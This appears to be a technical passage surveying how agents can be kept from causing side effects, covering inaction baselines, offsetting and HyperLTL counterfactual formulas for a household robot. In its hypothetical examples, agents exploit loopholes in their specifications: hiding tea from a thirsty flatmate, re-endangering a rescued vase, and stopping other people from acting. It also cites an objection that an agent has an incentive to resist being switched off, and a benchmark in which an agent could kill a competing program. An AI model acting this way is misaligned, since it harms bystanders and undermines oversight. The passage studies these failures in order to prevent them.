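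Limiting the number of eggs used is easier. An ordinary formula can require at least nine of the twelve propositions to be true at the last step, if the designer knows how many eggs the recipe needs. Weld and Etzioni suggest a `min-consume` constraint, under which the agent uses as little of a resource as it can. The designer then doesn't need to know the number, but the planner may have to examine every plan to find the one that uses the least. Minimal change, by inclusion or by count, also results in the agent using three eggs, and requires a similar amount of computation.

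A soft cost needs a single weight that deters unnecessary changes but still allows the ones the task requires. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) explain that the penalty should outweigh the small gain from walking through a vase instead of around it, but not the large reward for making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs.

### Undoing the good that the task did

An agent can also preserve conditions that the task was meant to change. Suppose the cup holds tea for a thirsty flatmate, the vocabulary includes `flatmate_thirsty`, which is true at the start, and the goal mentions only `delivered`. A restoration clause for `flatmate_thirsty` then requires the flatmate to be thirsty at the end. The robot can satisfy both the goal and the clause by leaving the tea on a study shelf that the flatmate can't reach. A minimal-change constraint also favours this plan, because it changes one fewer proposition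 than a delivery that lets the flatmate drink the tea.

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explain why this is hard to prevent. People often do a task for its consequences, but they can list all of them only when the task is simple, and a penalty on change treats the unlisted ones as damage. Requiring `delivered` to hold at the last step does not account for the flatmate.

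### When somebody else opens the door

An inertia clause compares the values of a proposition, regardless of who changed it. If a flatmate opens the back door while the robot is picking up the cup, `G ¬door_open` is false, even though the robot has not touched the door. If the flatmate can do this at any moment, the formula is realizable only if the robot can stop them, for instance by standing in the way. A restoration clause allows the flatmate to open the door but requires the robot to close it afterwards, even if the flatmate is still carrying furniture through it. A reachability clause allows both of them to use the door, but it gives the robot a reason to stop the flatmate from eating the last biscuit, because nobody can bring it back.

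In 2016, Amodei and colleagues described penalizing an agent for the distance between the present state and the initial one as a very naive approach. They objected that the agent would resist every other source of change, including natural processes and the actions of other agents. Klassen and colleagues quote the passage and reply that the naivety "does not stand out so much" in classical planning, which assumes that nobody else acts and nothing happens by itself. The reply is correct, but it means their results do not carry over to a shared house, where other people act.

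Weld and Etzioni make the same assumption, and they do not ask the agent to tidy up after others. They do consider how it could. Each constraint would get an extra argument naming whose changes it covers. With `self` the agent answers only for its own changes, with `Sam` it also cleans up after Sam and tries to keep him from violating the constraint, and with `everyone` it does this for all other agents. They raise three worries about the idea:

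- The agent has no representation of other people's goals, so its tidying may conflict with what they want. It also cannot easily tell when they have finished, and could tidy up while they are still working.
- People would probably find such an agent extremely annoying.
- In a complex world that the agent cannot fully observe, it might turn down useful work and spend all its time checking whether somebody is about to do something dangerous.

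The other party may also be a program. *ClashBench* (2026) tests coding agents that compete for a resource with an ordinary program that was already running. The agent's assigned task is benign, and nobody has put the agent in charge of scheduling. If the agent shut the other program down, a goal check on the agent's own task would not count the loss.

One way to assign responsibility is to constrain the robot's actions instead of the state. `G ¬open_door` forbids the robot, but not the flatmate, to open the door. *Task Success Is Not Enough* similarly includes in $W(\tau)$ only changes that the agent itself made. This works well when damage is the immediate effect of an action. It misses later, indirect damage, such as a vase that the wind knocks over because the robot left a window open. To attribute that damage to the robot, we have to ask whether the vase would have broken anyway.

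### Three baselines

Asking what would have happened anyway means measuring change against a baseline, and researchers have proposed three. Let $s_t$ be the state after $t$ steps, and let $I(s)$ be the state that follows $s$ if the robot does nothing for one step. In a deterministic world the baseline state $s'_t$ is then

- $s_0$ for the initial-state baseline
- $I^t(s_0)$ for the inaction baseline, which is the state after $t$ steps of doing nothing from the start
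- $I(s_{t-1})$ for the stepwise inaction baseline, which is the state if the robot had done nothing instead of its last action

The constraint or penalty compares $s_t$ with $s'_t$. Each baseline has a case that it handles badly.

In a small gridworld from the 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carries a plate of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent can reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it takes the sushi off the belt. With the initial-state baseline, agents with relative reachability or attainable utility penalties took the sushi off. With either of the other baselines, they left it on the belt, because the person would have eaten it if the agent had done nothing.

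The 2020 paper defines this failure precisely. An extra reward creates an interference incentive if, with the task reward set to zero, some policy earns more of it than the default policy does. Suppose the agent can let the food be eaten or keep it uneaten, and the next task needs uneaten food with probability $F(0)$ and eaten food with probability $F(1)$. A reward for future tasks then encourages interference whenever

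$$F(0) > (1-\gamma)\,F(1)$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent leaves the food alone only if the next task is at least 100 times as likely to require it eaten as uneaten. The remedy is to give credit for a future task only to the extent that the task would also have been achievable after following the default policy. Krakovna and colleagues prove that, in deterministic worlds, this removes the incentive to interfere. In the sushi gridworld, it reduced interference from every episode to none with exact computation, and from 0.64 to 0.05 per episode with a neural network estimate.

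In one test, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls off the end and breaks. The vase breaks in the inaction baseline, so the rescued vase counts as a deviation for as long as it stays whole. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, which is called offsetting. In the 2018 experiments, the inaction baseline led to offsetting with most of the penalties, but not with those that counted only lost options and ignored changes the agent could reverse. No penalty led to offsetting with the stepwise baseline, which penalizes each action only once, when the agent takes it.

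Suppose an agent has to open the front door to go shopping, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. A stepwise comparison of present states would miss this, because the vase is still whole when the door opens. The usual correction is to simulate what happens if the agent does nothing from then on. This penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door, even if it closes the door afterwards. After that, the baseline includes the broken vase, so the agent has no reason to close the door. The inaction baseline does better, because if the agent had stayed at home, the vase would be whole.

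| Baseline | Person eating sushi | Vase rescued from the belt | Open door and wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | Takes the food away | Leaves the vase safe | Closes the door |
| Inaction | Leaves the person alone | Puts the vase back | Closes the door |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the person alone | Leaves the vase safe | Leaves the door open |

No row of the table is right in every case. Closing the door and putting the vase back are both offsetting, but the effects they undo relate differently to the task. Opening the door was a means of getting to the shop, whereas saving the vase was the purpose of the task.

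Krakovna and colleagues favoured the stepwise baseline in 2018 and the inaction baseline in 2020. Their later proposal relies on the task reward to specify which effects belong to the task, for example by rewarding the agent in every state where the vase is whole, not just once for moving it. That is reasonable, since the designer does have to specify the task. Lindner and colleagues have three objections. First, a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore other damage in those states. Second, some tasks have no recognizable state of completion. Third, an agent that is rewarded for as long as the vase is whole has an incentive to prevent anyone from switching it off. They conclude that offsetting is unsolved. The last objection applies less to a temporal formula, which is either true or false of a run and doesn't give more reward for a longer one.

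In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) suggest a compromise in which the agent plans several steps at a time and compares the plan with doing nothing over the same period. If opening and closing the door both fall within that period, the agent has a reason to close it. It has no reason to reverse changes from long ago. Reversing those could do serious harm, because people may have made decisions that rely on them. However, the length of the period is a guess, and the comparison misses damage that appears after it ends.

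### Comparing two runs in one formula

The initial-state baseline needs only one trace for the comparison. The other baselines also need a second run that never takes place, so LTL cannot express them. Suppose one house has a timer that opens the back door at step 4, whatever the robot does, and another house has no timer. In both houses, the robot pushes the door at step 4 and it opens. The traces are the same, but the robot made a difference only in the second house, so no formula about a single trace can give the right answer for both.

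A HyperLTL formula can relate several traces. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, designed the logic for security policies, which often relate several runs of a program. A formula begins with quantifiers over traces, $\forall\pi$ or $\exists\pi$, and each proposition is labelled with the trace it refers to, so $p_\pi$ means "$p$ is true on $\pi$". CTL* also has quantifiers, but only one trace is in scope at a time.

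One of their policies is a close model for side effects. It requires that for every run there be another in which all secret inputs are replaced by a dummy value and an ordinary user observes exactly the same thing:

$$\forall\pi.\,\exists\pi'.\;(\mathsf{G}\,\lambda_{\pi'}) \wedge \pi =_L \pi'$$

Here $\lambda$ means that the secret inputs have the dummy value, and $=_L$ means that the two runs agree on everything the ordinary user can see. For the robot, its actions replace the secret inputs, doing nothing replaces the dummy value, and the protected propositions replace what the user sees.

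Copied directly, the formula has a loophole. If the flatmate may open the door at any time, then for every run in which the robot opens it there is an idle run in which the flatmate happens to open it at the same step. The two runs match, and the robot escapes blame. The comparison therefore has to hold everyone else's behaviour fixed. Let $E$ be a set of propositions that record what everything other than the robot does, such as `flatmate_opens`. Let `idle` be true when the robot does nothing, and `policy` when it does what its policy prescribes. With exemption set $X$, the two-run inertia clause is

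$$\forall\pi.\,\forall\pi'.\;\Big(\mathsf{G}\,policy_\pi \wedge \mathsf{G}\,idle_{\pi'} \wedge \bigwedge_{e \in E}\mathsf{G}(e_\pi \leftrightarrow e_{\pi'})\Big) \rightarrow \bigwedge_{p \,\in\, P \setminus X}\mathsf{G}(p_\pi \leftrightarrow p_{\pi'})$$

The quantifiers have to range over all runs possible in the house, since a robot that follows its policy may never produce an idle run. HyperLTL traces are infinite, so a robot that has finished its errand counts as idle from then on.

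The next table applies three constraints to the back door.

| What happens | Inertia | Restoration | Two-run inertia |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot opens the door and leaves it open | violated | violated | violated |
| The flatmate opens it, and the robot leaves it alone | violated | violated | satisfied |
| The flatmate opens it, and the robot closes it | violated | satisfied | violated |

The two-run clause lets the robot walk through a door that the flatmate has opened, but forbids it to tidy up after the flatmate. Replacing the last $\mathsf{G}$ with $\mathsf{F}\mathsf{G}$ gives a restoration clause, which lets the robot open the door itself as long as the two runs agree from some point on.

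That version also reproduces offsetting. On the conveyor belt, the vase is broken in the idle run, so $\mathsf{F}\mathsf{G}(vase\_intact_\pi \leftrightarrow vase\_intact_{\pi'})$ requires the robot to let it break in the end. The strict version forbids the rescue altogether. For a proposition with a clearly better value, the designer can keep only one direction:

$$\mathsf{G}(vase\_intact_{\pi'} \rightarrow vase\_intact_\pi)$$

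If the vase would have survived without the robot, it must also survive with the robot present, and the robot is allowed to catch a falling vase. This is probably the best clause for the vase, but whoever writes it has to know which value is better, and that is harder to say for a door.

The formula uses only universal quantifiers, so a program can check it in time polynomial in the number of states. Formulas that mix $\forall$ and $\exists$ are harder to check. Planning requires such a formula because the planner looks for one run of the robot that compares well with all the relevant idle runs. *Hyperproperties for Robotics* (2019) plans directly from HyperLTL objectives. *AutoHyper* (2023) describes this approach as defining a shortest path as a path to the goal such that every other path to the goal takes at least as long. It also reports that such encodings do not compete with dedicated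 planners. For learning, Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour (2025) turn a HyperLTL formula into a numerical reward in *HypRL* and train one policy for each quantified trace. They tested it on tasks such as coordinating a firefighter and a medic, not on side effects.

In a deterministic house, the planner can more simply keep two copies of the world, one in which the robot acts and one in which it stands still. It defines a proposition `same_door` that is true when the door has the same position in both, so `G same_door` is an ordinary LTL formula. This makes the search larger, since 128 labels become 16,384 pairs.

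### What "doing nothing" has to mean

All of this depends on how we model inaction, and different models lead to different verdicts. Krakovna and colleagues model it as an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. A related definition, which Lindner and colleagues attribute to Armstrong and Levinstein, is the state the world would be in if nobody had ever deployed the agent. The two differ because a robot parked in the hall can affect people just by being there.

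Stopping is sometimes dangerous, as for a robot carrying a heavy box (Amodei and colleagues) or a car on a motorway (Lindner and colleagues). The problem is worst for the stepwise baseline, where the default at every moment is that the agent stops. Krakovna and colleagues concede that on a winding road this default always leads to a crash, so a car would face no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats. A default of following the road would fix this, but that default is hard to define without referring to the task. Amodei and colleagues suggest comparing with a policy that is known to be safe, even if it does the task poorly.

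Researchers disagree about what the baseline is for. Lindner and colleagues say it should be a safe policy. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) say it should represent what happens by default, however bad, because the agent did not cause those outcomes. The second view fits the question of responsibility better, and it works for a robot that starts its errand standing still in a kitchen. It works badly for an agent already in control of something, because any harm smaller than the disaster that would happen by default is then excused.

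The model must also predict what other people will do. Krakovna and colleagues consider a person who walks into the room and, one time in ten, knocks over a vase. The agent should not interfere in that one case, and should not break the vase in the other nine. Comparing the real run with an average over all ten would not distinguish the two situations, so the idle run has to use the same random events as the real one. The researchers do not know how to implement this outside a simulation.

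People also react to the robot. Suppose the flatmate opens the back door only when the robot rings a bell. No idle run then has the same value of `flatmate_opens` at every step, the condition in the two-run formula is never met, and the robot may have as many doors opened as it likes. One repair is to record in $E$ how the flatmate would respond to each thing the robot might do, instead of what they actually do. Finkbeiner and Siber (2023), in *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics*, offer another. They add to temporal logic an operator for "if this had been so, that would have been so", which refers to the runs closest to the real one. In their notation

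$$(\mathsf{G}\,idle) \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} (\mathsf{G}\,\neg door\_open)$$

means that if the robot had been idle throughout, the door would have stayed closed. One run is closer than another if its differences from the real run are a subset of the other's, much as in Winslett's approach, and the designer chooses which propositions count. If no idle run matches the flatmate's behaviour exactly, the operator uses the nearest one, in which the bell is silent and the door stays shut. The robot is then responsible for the door. Finkbeiner and Siber prove that a program can decide whether a given trace satisfies such a formula.

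In a detailed enough model, almost any action by the robot changes nearly everything that happens later. Lindner and colleagues point out that in a chaotic environment the real run and the idle run soon have little in common, so a strong penalty on their differences keeps the agent from acting at all, and a weak one does not separate damage from ordinary drift. An agent that predicts better detects more of these differences, which makes the problem worse. Coarse propositions help because they leave out details such as air currents, which none of the robot's seven propositions cover, but the same coarseness hid the scratches on the floor. They also do not always help, because a small disturbance can grow until it affects something as coarse as the weather.
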